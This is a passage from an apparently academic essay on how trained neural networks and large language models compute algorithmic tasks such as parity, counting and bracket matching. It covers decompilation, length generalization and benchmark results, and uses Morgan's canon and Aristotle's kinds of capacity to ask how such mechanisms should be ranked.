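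When a trained network is translated into a program, most of the shortening comes from pruning. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer network translated into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of more than 16 million. Both shrank to the same three-line program, which calculates each symbol's share of the string and outputs the symbol with the largest share.

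One recovered program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages over the whole string to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start symbol. The start symbol's share is 1/n, as in Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer. The program then applies three rules:

- another opening bracket may follow if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start symbol's share,
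- a closing bracket may follow if the opening share is larger,
- the string may end if the two shares are equal.

A program for copying strings without repeated symbols recovered the induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models. Each position first records the symbol before it. To continue a copy of 14, 23, 6, 9 after writing 23, the network finds the position that recorded 23 and outputs the symbol there, 6. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this mechanism doesn't depend on content. It can complete any name that occurred earlier in a text.

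The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which the researchers had a network that generalized to longer inputs. It recovered no short program for Parity, addition or copying strings with repeated symbols, and none of those networks generalized. Of 17 formal languages, 14 had a network that generalized, and the method worked on nine of them. The five failures were:

- strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row,
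- brackets nested up to three deep,
- strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four,
- repetitions of abab,
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0.

The networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep yielded programs, so three levels seem unlikely to need a fundamentally more complicated method. In all five failures, the network relied on layer normalization in a way that a fixed factor could not reproduce. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction method can miss a short program for this reason. They consider such cases uncommon, but five of the 14 languages here fall into this group. Failure to extract a program is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple method.

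The researchers also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed.

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
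| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A network that generalizes usually yields a program, but the last column shows that the program can vary with the seed. The two successes in the bottom row show that a network can have a short program and still fail on longer inputs.

Some networks gave nearly perfect answers on the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. The researchers tried to decompile six of these again, this time matching their behaviour only on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They succeeded with three. The other three apparently reached their correct answers by a tangled computation, although layer normalization may again have hidden a simpler one.

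### Several descriptions and mixed methods

One objection to all these techniques is that more than one description can fit the same network. Some of these descriptions differ only in detail. After pruning, the ten networks for the most frequent symbol had seven wiring patterns but shared a single program, because the program doesn't specify which layer or attention head does each job. Other descriptions make different predictions, so further tests can distinguish them. For example, comparing the states after 10 and 100 would distinguish the two Parity machines.

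This reply works only for descriptions that somebody has thought to test. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative method, so a list drawn from existing theory would have left it out. They call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient", meaning that a model without the associative pattern does not use the associative method, but a different method might produce the same pattern. Decompilation depends less on prior guesses, but its 90 percent threshold allows a program's output to differ from the network's on up to one input in ten.

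A network may also mix methods, which Beckmann and Queloz call "parallel mechanisms". They regard this as a deep difference between language models and human understanding. The parity-associative models combine an easy rule that narrows down the answers with a more elaborate procedure that picks one. Describing such a network as using a single method would be misleading, and so would averaging over inputs that engage its parts differently.

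Well-chosen edits can separate the parts of a network's method. When Li and colleagues compared sequences whose final orders had the same parity, both kinds of model showed the doubling pattern. When the parities differed, the associative models still showed doubling, but the parity-associative models resolved the difference all at once in their early layers. Deleting a part can also work, as when removing one pathway from the recurrent networks revealed a correct automaton masked by a shortcut.

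These results describe how a network treats a type of input. To find out which part produced a particular answer, researchers would have to edit that run, and one edit may not be enough if either part could have produced the answer alone.

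## Tests of large language models

Most of the networks described so far were small, and each learned one artificial task. A large language model has billions of weights and first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge, varied collection, a stage called pretraining. Findings about small networks may not carry over to large language models, because pretraining could teach a model something that thousands of examples of a single task do not, or could fail to teach it something that a small network learns easily. Researchers have studied this question since at least 2022, when Cem Anil and colleagues published *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*.

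### Five models answering without reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues gave 17 of their 19 tasks to five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned off reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate text before answering, because the seven theories concern a single pass. Each prompt described the task in English, gave three solved examples of size 12, and asked for the answer in JSON, a standard data format. Test inputs ranged in size from 8 to 128. A task counted as easy if at least one model reached the 90 percent threshold at size 128.

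The models succeeded robustly on only two tasks, checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether a particular connection appears in a list. Both require finding only a single item. The models failed Parity, as small transformers had. They also failed Majority and Index (reporting the item at a given place in a list), which small transformers learn. However, they succeeded on the connection task, which small transformers had failed when the only label was the final answer.

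C-RASP matched 12 of the 17 outcomes, more than any other theory, while TC0 matched four. But 15 of the 17 tasks were hard, so predicting failure on every task would have been more accurate than all seven theories.

The language models' results differ from those of the small transformers partly because the tests differed. For Index, the small transformers received each position as its own symbol and trained on up to 65,536 examples. The language models received each position as an ordinary number, such as 57, so they also had to count to find that item in the list.

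On Majority, the inputs were more alike, but the threshold was strict. About 14 percent of random 128-bit strings have 63 or 64 ones, the totals on either side of the boundary. A model that guessed on those strings and was right on all the others would get 93 percent correct. After the rescaling that sets guessing to zero, it would score 85 percent and fail. A model could therefore fail even if it can usually tell which bit is more common. Still, small transformers met the same threshold on strings twice as long.

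### The same tasks with reasoning

When Altabaa and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, it solved most of the tasks through size 128, including Parity. The exceptions were the bracket tasks, binary addition, and checking whether three given positions all hold a 1.

The bracket failures probably came from the answer format. GPT-5 had to list all the symbols that could legally come next at every point in the string. A string of 128 bracket pairs requires 257 lists, and one wrong list made the whole answer wrong. In binary addition, 3 to 25 percent of responses, depending on the format, reached the length limit before giving an answer, and the researchers counted these as errors. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes but would not have changed any grade.

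Reasoning models become less reliable as problems grow. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on adding lists of numbers, matching brackets, Parity and Index, with up to 500 items. They described the chance of a correct answer on n items by the formula

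p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on a problem of size zero, p_∞ is the limit of the success rate as problems grow, and ν sets how fast the rate declines. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of weights multiplied ν by about 1.6.

A model that followed the right procedure but made a random error about once every 364 steps would produce much the same curve. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether the model applies a correct rule unreliably or uses a method that doesn't suit long inputs.

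### Counting identical items

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models rows of identical symbols and asked how many symbols there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 symbols and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger models, reached 317.

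Accuracy typically fell from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range of lengths one-tenth the capacity. Random slips can't explain this. If each symbol carried the same small risk of error, accuracy after n symbols would be e^(−n/ν). It would fall to 80 percent at 0.22ν, 50 percent at 0.69ν and 20 percent at 1.61ν, so the drop from 80 to 20 percent would span about twice the capacity. The models seem instead to use a method that works up to some length and then fails.

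Turning reasoning on produced a median change of zero in counting capacity across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models, although the reasoning versions wrote a median of 224 times as much text. Dai and Fan explain that a note such as "40 so far" is useless if the model can't find where it stopped, and nothing in a run of identical symbols marks the place. Three models handled other long tasks, such as following a chain of pointers, at loads up to several times their counting capacities. GPT-5 may have managed Parity on 128 random bits because random bits contain recognisable stretches. The explanation also fits the finding by Kraus and colleagues that numbered markers in a prompt generally improve accuracy.

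Dai and Fan also probed the internal layers of six open models. When the true count exceeded a model's capacity, readings from an early layer still rose with the count, though more slowly than before, while readings from the last layer fell. The models therefore contained information about the size of the count that their answers did not reflect, but no probed layer held the exact count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise looks for the cause of counting failures in a model's internal computation.

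### Models from September 2026

The newest results come from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released that September. The models read long lists of assignments to variables and had to give the final values. They did well when values never changed or when new values overwrote old ones. When the assignments added to a variable or swapped two variables, accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads).

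These inputs are far longer than the ones older models failed on without reasoning, so the two results don't contradict each other. The TC0 bound at most rules out tracking the swaps, so it doesn't explain every failure. The models also failed on the addition tasks, which the same paper proves an idealized transformer can represent at every length.

Olmo-3-Hybrid, a smaller open model with 7 billion weights, combines attention with the recurrent layers of Gated DeltaNet. It performed at chance on the swapping task at every length, even with the best of six prompt formats. Yet much smaller hybrid networks trained only on this task learned it at their training lengths. The architecture can therefore learn the task, but training on general text did not produce an ability that any of the six formats elicited.

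### What pretraining changes

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) checked pretrained models against the predictions of C-RASP with positional tests. It used two kinds of task, copying a string and finding the neighbour of a given symbol. According to the theory, length generalization is possible if the symbol occurs only once, or if the network has to find the first of several occurrences. The theory predicts trouble with finding the last occurrence and with copying strings that repeat symbols. Finding the left neighbour should be as easy as finding the right one.

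The researchers tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. All the models were better at finding the right neighbour than the left one, and better at copying forwards than backwards, whatever the prompt or string length. They also did poorly at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, even though this should be learnable, and copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, even though this should be hard.

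The models had the predicted trouble with repeated symbols in longer texts. When they copied about 500 tokens of scrambled pseudo-Latin, their errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the text. Such errors would be expected from induction heads, which find an earlier match and copy whatever followed it.

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task to separate the effects of pretraining from those of the architecture. The training strings had up to 100 symbols and the test strings had 101 to 200. Among runs that fitted their training data, the model was perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and made errors on every task without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

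The failures included one-hop induction, the task of finding what followed the last occurrence of a symbol, on which some small transformers had seemed to generalize. In this test every occurrence lay in the first half of the string, so the network had to look far back, which the earlier test had rarely required. The distance may not be the only reason for the different result, because GPT-2 also uses a different positional encoding from the ones that had worked for the small transformers.

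It is less clear whether the pretrained models could already copy backwards. Veitsman and colleagues call the asymmetry a sign of "a latent ability", but they also write that further training works by "explicitly teaching the model its missing capacities". Training changes the weights, so success afterwards doesn't show that the original weights had the ability. There is better evidence that the original models already had the mechanism for backward copying, in a weaker form. Disabling the attention heads that retrieve a symbol's left neighbour severely impaired backward copying in those models but left forward copying intact.

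The researchers trained only one model further, and it was small by current standards. They leave open whether such limits matter for larger models trained on much longer texts.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the observable behaviour. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of anxiety.

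Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, reformulate the distinction without the word "knowledge". On their definition, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions". They complain that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a language model's successes but almost never to excuse its failures. They describe three ways in which a competent model can fail:

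- the test may require an additional, unrelated ability,
- the model may have too little computation available when it answers,
- another process inside the model may interfere, as the shortcut did in the recurrent networks that had learned a correct automaton.

Work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on grammar gives an example of a test requirement unrelated to the ability being tested. One can ask a model which is the better sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or check to which of the two it assigns the higher probability. The second method often gives better results because it does not require the model to make judgements about sentences.

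Such explanations can be hard to confirm or rule out. Language models do worse on analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet is scrambled. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf consider a demand unrelated to the ability being tested if the failure arises in parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds.

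This criterion is difficult to apply to a model that nobody can inspect. But without some check, one could explain away any failure by naming a possible distraction. Researchers can at least vary the suspected cause while keeping the weights fixed, and see whether the model then succeeds.

Tokenization is often suspected of causing such failures. A token may contain several characters, so a model that receives 1011 as one token has to know which digits it contains before it can count the 1s. Altabaa and colleagues put spaces between the bits in their Parity prompts, so tokenization is unlikely to explain the failures there. But they wrote the numbers for binary addition as unbroken strings of bits, whereas their small transformers received each bit separately, so tokenization might have contributed to the language models' failures on addition. Dai and Fan found that the form of the input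 can matter a great deal, with one model counting up to 89 when commas separated the symbols but only to 19 when section signs (§) did.

The required answer format can also cause failures, as the bracket tasks suggest. Dai and Fan tested this for counting by asking for the answer in words or as separate digits. Counting capacity did not consistently rise or fall, which is evidence against the format being the cause.

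Turning off reasoning limits a model's computation by an amount that depends on the length of the answer. For Parity, the model writes little more than one bit, so it has roughly one pass to find the answer. For binary addition, it writes up to 129 bits, so it has many passes and can read the bits it has already written. GPT-5 succeeded on Parity with reasoning, so its earlier failure did not reflect all that its weights could do. However, the counting results suggest that more reasoning does not always reveal a hidden ability.

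### One pass, written steps and tools

When a model has access to code, its success may depend on something outside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary software that prepares the prompts, runs the tools and tracks the state of the work.

With a harness that runs code, a model can solve Parity by writing a one-line program that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd or even. The model recognises the task and writes the program, but the computer running it does the counting. A correct answer for a million bits is therefore evidence that the model can program, not that its own layers can track parity over that length, with or without written steps.

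| System | Where the computation happens | Whose capacity the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one pass | In a fixed number of layers | The trained weights, used once |
| Model with written steps | In repeated passes over a growing text | The same weights, used repeatedly with the text as memory |
| Model with tools | Partly in the model, partly in other programs | The model, harness and tools together |

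By this classification, Altabaa and colleagues' Parity test without reasoning measures roughly what the weights can do in one pass. Their test of GPT-5 with reasoning and the tests by Laber and colleagues measure what a model can do with written steps. The model's own weights produce those steps, so success with them still counts as something the trained model can do, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered in one pass.

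Tools don't remove every limit of the model either. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of symbols into a tool call, without counting them. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred symbols and then made errors. A program that counts perfectly will return the wrong number if the model gives it the wrong string. If the harness passes the original file straight to the program, this source of error disappears, and the score can rise without any change in the model's weights.

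## Which capacity corresponds to an exercised faculty

Suppose a trained LSTM correctly judges whether round brackets are properly nested in every string of up to ten symbols. To apply Morgan's canon to its answers, we have to decide whether to rank what the LSTM architecture can represent, what this network has learned, or what it computed when it judged one particular string. We could also avoid ranking networks and ask only which explanation the evidence favours.

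### Three explanations of the same answers

There are 2,046 strings of one to ten round brackets, and 64 of them are correctly nested. At least three mechanisms would get all of them right:

- a lookup table, which stores the verdict for each string,
- a counter, which goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one, and rejects the string if the count drops below zero or does not end at zero,
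- a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket, and rejects the string if it has nothing to remove or something left over.

As with Parity, any longer string distinguishes the table from the counter and the stack. But no string distinguishes the counter from the stack, because the items on the stack are all identical and it records only how many there are. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines a counter as a stack that can hold only one kind of symbol.

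The difference matters once there are square brackets too. A network could keep one count for each type of bracket, or it could store the brackets in order. The string ([)] is not correctly nested, and a network that stores the order can detect the error at the third symbol, but one that keeps only the counts cannot.

| Symbol read | Round count | Square count | Stack, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
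| ( | 1 | 0 | ( |
| [ | 1 | 1 | ( [ |
| ) | 0 | 1 | Reject: the top item is [ |
| ] | 0 | 0 | |

Neither count drops below zero and both end at zero, so the counters wrongly accept the string. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, a 2021 survey, explains why no arrangement of counters would help. The number of states counters can represent grows polynomially with the length of the string, but two types of bracket require exponentially many. For example, ten opening brackets can appear in 1,024 orders, each of which needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters can distinguish only 11 cases, from no round brackets to ten.

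Random test strings would rarely reveal this. Of the 1,048,576 strings of ten symbols, 1,344 are correct. The two counters accept those and 4,200 others, so they classify 99.6 percent of the strings correctly. A network that rejected every string would do slightly better, at 99.9 percent.

A network can reject ([)] without a stack. The string contains [ immediately followed by ), which never happens in a correct string, so two counters and a check on neighbouring symbols would be enough. The string ([())] has no such pair, so a network with only those mechanisms would accept it, while a stack would reject it. To rule out the table as well, we can put five more pairs of round brackets around this string and five around the correct string ([()]). Each is then 16 symbols long and has no entry in the table. Of the mechanisms considered so far, only the stack accepts the correct string and rejects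 the other.

Suzgun and colleagues had their networks list, at every point in a string, all the symbols that could legally come next. This task reveals more from each string, because a stack and the counters can give different answers even when the string is correct. After ([, a stack allows only ] as a closing bracket, whereas the counters also allow ).

When there is only one type of bracket, we have to look inside the network. The strings `(()` and `(` both leave one bracket open, so a counter is in the same state after either, while a table that stores whole strings has to keep them separate. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) reports that probes could read the nesting depth from transformers trained on a single bracket type. The paper uses "stack" in its title and "counter" in its results section. Either word fits when there is one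 bracket type, because the depth of the stack is the count.

We could test whether the network uses the stored depth by raising it by one in the middle of a string and checking whether the network now needs an extra closing bracket to accept the string. With two bracket types, a network with only counters stores no order, but in a network with a stack, we could swap the stored order after it reads ([ and leave both counts at 1. The network should then accept ([)], which it normally rejects.

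### Aristotle's three knowers

In *De Anima* II.5 (J. A. Smith's translation, on the website Classics in the History of Psychology), Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which a person is "a knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are a kind that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because they can use that knowledge whenever they like, unless something external prevents it. Someone who is currently recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Aristotle compares the first two senses to calling a boy a potential general and calling an adult one.

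Burnyeat, a historian of philosophy who wrote a long study of the chapter, stresses that the steps between these senses differ in kind. Learning replaces ignorance with its opposite, as heating replaces cold with warmth, but using knowledge preserves the state it starts from. This is why Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder.

Neural networks fit this scheme well in one respect, because training changes the weights and running the trained network on an input does not. Learned capacity then corresponds to the adult who could command an army, and exercised capacity to the general commanding one in battle.

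Expressive capacity fits less well. The boy can become a general by a route that other boys have taken, but an architecture's expressive capacity also includes weights that no known training procedure finds. As Burnyeat notes, potentiality in Aristotle's physics is "not the bare concept of possibility". The boy's proper counterpart is therefore an untrained network together with a way of training it, and that network can become only what the training can reach. Someone can write down weights that compute Parity, but ordinary training keeps missing them, so expressive capacity in this case is weaker than even Aristotle's weakest sense of "able".

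### Ranking by the architecture

One could still argue that the canon should rank architectures. A proof can establish what an architecture can represent for inputs of every length, whereas no test is long enough to establish what a network has learned. The proof's result also doesn't depend on the prompt, the random initialization or the choice of test strings. And Morgan wanted to compare kinds of animal, so it might seem natural to compare kinds of network and treat the accidents of a single training run like an individual animal's upbringing.

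The bracket example shows the problem with ranking by expressive capacity. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes a recurrent network of 23 units that operates a stack. The researchers designed it by hand to confirm that a solution for two bracket types existed before they searched for one. Three networks could share this design but have different weights, so that one has a working stack, another has two counters, and the third has random weights and no training on brackets. A ranking by expressive capacity puts all three on the same level, although the third answers at random. The canon is a rule for interpreting actions, but this ranking doesn't depend on what the networks do.

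Defenders of the view can point out that expressive limits can rule out an explanation, as in the example of the five cups. A recurrent network with a 64-bit state cannot track the order of more than 64 open brackets of two types, so it has no rule that works at every depth. Anyone who ranks networks in another way should accept this. But the table, the counters and a stack of up to 64 brackets all remain possible, and the limit gives no reason to prefer one of them.

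### Ranking by what the network has learned

Learned capacity better matches what Morgan meant by a faculty. A network's weights persist between runs, as an animal's abilities persist while it sleeps, and they differ between two networks of the same design.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, provide a detailed account of this kind of capacity. They identify a language model by its architecture and its parameters together, so a bare architecture is not yet something that has capabilities. They start from an old analysis of human abilities, according to which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. For a model M and a task φ, this becomes:

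A model M can do φ if and only if there are background conditions under which M reliably succeeds at φ when its output is best explained by its being directed at φ.

The clause about explanation replaces "trying", and Harding and Sharadin do not insist that models really try. The clause is meant to exclude successes that come about in the wrong way. In their example, Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen all the vases and memorised their labels. His success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

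One proposed test of whether an output is directed at a task is to alter the input and see whether the output changes only when the alteration matters to the task. For bracket matching, turning ([]) into ([)] matters, but swapping round and square brackets throughout the string does not. A network with two counters correctly gives the same answer after the swap, but it fails the test because it accepts ([)] as well as ([]). Its answers are better explained as checking each bracket type separately, a different task that it performs reliably.

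If a network never produces an output directed at correct nesting, the definition's "if" clause is never satisfied, and the conditional is true simply because there is no counterexample. Harding and Sharadin advise against crediting a model with an ability that it tries to use on only a narrow range of questions, which rules out most such cases.

Critics often object that learned capacity depends on what one tests. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) reports that transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on sequences of up to 400 made far more errors as soon as the length passed 50. We can't say whether these networks can count without specifying how far. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of relativity, and distinguish a general ability from one that holds only in a particular setting. Kevin could work quite well for an auctioneer who deals only in vases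 he has seen. Similarly, a lookup table gives a network the ability to judge strings of up to ten brackets, and within that range it ranks equally with the stack. The ranking changes at 11 symbols. Having to specify a range is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single score, but claims about human abilities need one too, and that doesn't make them arbitrary.

Prompting raises a harder problem. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as a background condition, along with the way the system splits text into tokens and picks its output. On their account, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another has the capability, just as Kevin keeps his eye for vases in a dark room. But they allow any procedure for turning a question into a prompt, even one that works out the answer and puts it in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question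 is and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly says 57. It would also say 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the instruction explains the output better than an ability to add does.

A less extreme prompt might describe, step by step, how to use a stack and leave the model to carry out the steps. The model's answers would then respond to the right changes in the input, so it would meet the definition of being able to check nesting. Some readers will think the prompt deserves part of the credit. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. The ability to check nesting then belongs to the model with its instructions if every test includes them, and to the model alone if the prompts vary. They regard this choice as largely conventional, so two researchers could rank the same weights differently without disagreeing about any fact.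 The researchers would need to report which convention they used.

### Ranking by the computation on the occasion

The canon refers to the exercise of a faculty, which suggests ranking the computation that actually produced the answer, since an unused ability does not help explain what happened. Thomas reads Morgan this way. He says to choose the lowest process that could explain the action unless there is compelling evidence that the animal could use a higher process and "had, in fact, used" it.

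Learned and exercised capacity differ in a network that has a stack but has also memorised the answers for short strings. Given ([]), the network might retrieve the stored answer without using the stack. Four networks of the same design could all correctly accept this string.

| What the weights contain | Ranked by architecture | Ranked by learned capacity | Ranked by the computation for ([]) |
|---|---|---|---|
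| Table | Stack | Table | Table |
| Two counters | Stack | Counters | Counters |
| Stack | Stack | Stack | Stack |
| Stack, and a table for short strings | Stack | Stack | Table |

The last row matters in practice because, if the answer for ([]) came from the table, it is no evidence of how the network will handle a string of 16 symbols, even though the network would handle that string well. An observer who credits the stack with this answer, and so expects the network to handle the longer string, is correct about the network but has relied on a faulty argument.

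Researchers seldom know which computation produced a given answer. Nobody has traced most answers from large language models, and many models have weights that outsiders cannot inspect. Harding and Sharadin make a related point about their own test, which cannot separate capabilities that lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. They expect that researchers will sometimes have to intervene on a model's internal states to find the best explanation. Not knowing the mechanism is a reason to withhold a verdict about the occasion, but it does not justify ranking something else and treating the result as if it were about the occasion. Morgan was in much the same position with the Maltese terrier, and he offered only a possible history.

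In some cases, the answer may not come from a single computation. If the table and the stack both send "correct" to the output, and either signal would have been enough, then both contributed. We could describe this fully and still be unable to assign a rank.

Morgan, too, treated single occasions mainly as evidence about which faculties an animal has. This suggests that the two capacities play different roles. A claim that a network has a stack is about its weights, but the evidence for it has to come from at least one occasion on which the network used the stack rather than the table. The strings of 16 symbols are useful because they create such occasions.

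### Doing without a ranking

The tests in the bracket example did not depend on ranking the three mechanisms. Each mechanism implied different results on the test strings, so the tests could distinguish them. Fitzpatrick recommends this procedure for studying animals and calls it "Evidentialism". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both him and Cameron Buckner among the critics who would weaken or abandon the canon.

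Evidence can favour a stack over a table without any assumption about which mechanism is "higher". Suppose that a network has a table for short strings and guesses on all others. Its chance of getting ten long strings right is 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1 percent. A network with a working stack would almost certainly get all ten right. Ten correct answers therefore favour the stack over the table by about 1,000 to 1. If we had thought the table a hundred times more probable beforehand, we should now think the stack about ten times more probable.

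With one bracket type, no string separates a counter from a stack. A defender of the canon could say that we should then assume the counter, but an evidentialist would reply that we need reasons to think a counter more likely before testing, and that such reasons exist. Suzgun and colleagues trained small LSTMs on tasks with one and two bracket types. With one type, nine out of ten networks judged every string of 52 to 100 symbols correctly, and the tenth made one mistake. With two types that had to nest correctly, the best of ten LSTMs handled only 52 percent of its own training strings. Those networks had just four hidden units, so their failure is weak evidence about larger ones. Still, there are grounds to expect a counter in a small LSTM that handles brackets, because training has produced counters but not stacks in similar networks.

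This expectation matches what the canon implies, but it is based on training results. Such results could support the opposite presumption for another architecture. Networks with a built-in stack, for example, learned to use it when they had to reverse strings. So the case for dropping the ranking is strong wherever training results exist. Where they don't, the canon would only supply a guess, and an evidentialist would prefer to say that the answer is unknown.

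### Whether training works like selection

If the argument that Clatterbuck and Sober found in Morgan carried over to networks, the canon would have more support than a guess. The argument assumes that a new faculty needs a new advantage. A counter already gets every string of round brackets right, so a stack would give the network no advantage and, on that assumption, training would not have favored adding one.

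Like selection, gradient training acts on a computation only through its effect on the outcome, which here is the loss. If a stack gives the same answers as the counter, those answers cannot produce a lower loss.

But a network can learn a stricter rule without performing any better on the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes transformers trained on a million strings of round brackets. Two rules fit these strings equally well, because half of the strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other requires correct nesting. Strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, such as ))((, appeared only in the test. According to *Patterning* (2026), networks trained separately on such data fall into two groups, one for each rule, and the sizes of the groups depend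 on the architecture, regularization and random starting weights.

A network can apply the equal-count rule by checking only the final count, but the nesting rule also requires that the count never drop below zero along the way. Some networks learned this extra check even though it never changes a verdict on the training strings. The check may have brought some other advantage, such as greater confidence or smaller weights. But that would not save the argument, which depends on the lower faculty leaving nothing for the higher one to improve.

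Morgan's other assumption, that an animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, does not hold as a general rule either. In van Rossem and Saxe's Parity network, states merged to produce a general machine, and this eliminated the earlier lookup table, which Morgan's assumption implies should have survived.

If the higher faculty always includes the lower, the choice is between a counter alone and a counter plus a stack, and the second hypothesis assumes more. But if a network can have a stack without a separate counter, the choice may be between a counter alone and a stack alone. Each hypothesis then proposes one mechanism, so the reason for favouring the counter no longer applies.

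Some networks have the kind of layered structure Morgan had in mind. For example, certain models that track shuffled objects first compute whether the order is odd or even and then work out the rest. The argument could apply to such a network once someone has looked inside and found both parts, but by then the argument is no longer needed to decide whether the higher part exists.

Training can also be made more like Morgan's picture of evolution by penalizing every part of a network, as the minimum description length objective does. Each unit of a stack adds bits to the description of the network. For round brackets alone, those bits don't shorten the description of the data, so a network with a counter should get the better score. Under this objective, the advantage assumption holds almost by design. Standard training has no such penalty, apart from penalties on large weights, and large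 language models usually have far more weights than any one task needs.

### Whether a stack is higher than a counter

So far "higher" and "lower" have referred to types of machine, which may or may not correspond to anything psychological. Buckner observes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that the "lower" processes of comparative psychology are in practice reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning. That list includes neither counters nor stacks. A lookup table resembles rote association, but it is not simple in every sense, since it needs 1,398,100 entries to cover strings of up to ten symbols with two bracket types, whereas a stack never holds more than ten items for the same strings.

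Clatterbuck and Sober's two assumptions suggest defining "higher" by the range of behaviour a mechanism supports, which works for comparing one counter with one stack but does not work for comparing two counters with one stack. A stack can do everything one counter does and can also handle a second bracket type. But two counters can easily check that round and square brackets each balance separately, in any order relative to one another, so that ([)] counts as correct. A single stack cannot do this for strings of every length, because it would have to remove a round bracket that may lie under any number of square ones. Two counters and one stack can therefore each handle a task that the other cannot, so neither is higher.

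The results of Suzgun and colleagues show that this matters in practice. On long strings, their LSTMs typically got 99 percent right when the two types of bracket had to balance separately and 0.2 percent right when they had to nest. Ranking the networks by the nesting task would put them near the bottom, but a network with only a perfect stack would fail the separate balancing task, where the LSTMs did best.

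Yetman's work offers a more psychological dividing line, which is whether a system's behaviour depends on internal representations. Roughly, an internal state counts as a representation if it carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state is part of the mechanism behind the behaviour. Yetman thinks such representations probably underlie most higher cognition. A counter that controls a network's answers meets these conditions, because it carries the nesting depth and keeps the answers right on new strings, and a stack meets them too. By this standard, the table differs from the counter and the stack in a psychologically interesting way, but the counter and the stack do not differ from each other in that way.

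Comparisons with people raise the same difficulty. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, uses the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran". It is grammatical, and its nouns and verbs pair off from the inside outwards, like brackets, but most readers lose track of it. Linguists usually attribute this to performance limits and still credit people with a grammar that nests without limit, while Katzir counts language models' errors as errors of competence. There may be good grounds for treating the two differently, but they have to come from evidence about the mechanisms, because people and networks both fail on deep nesting. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns that critics often measure networks against an inflated picture of human competence. A researcher ranking a network against people on nested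 structure should therefore test both at the same depths and with the same aids, such as pencil and paper.
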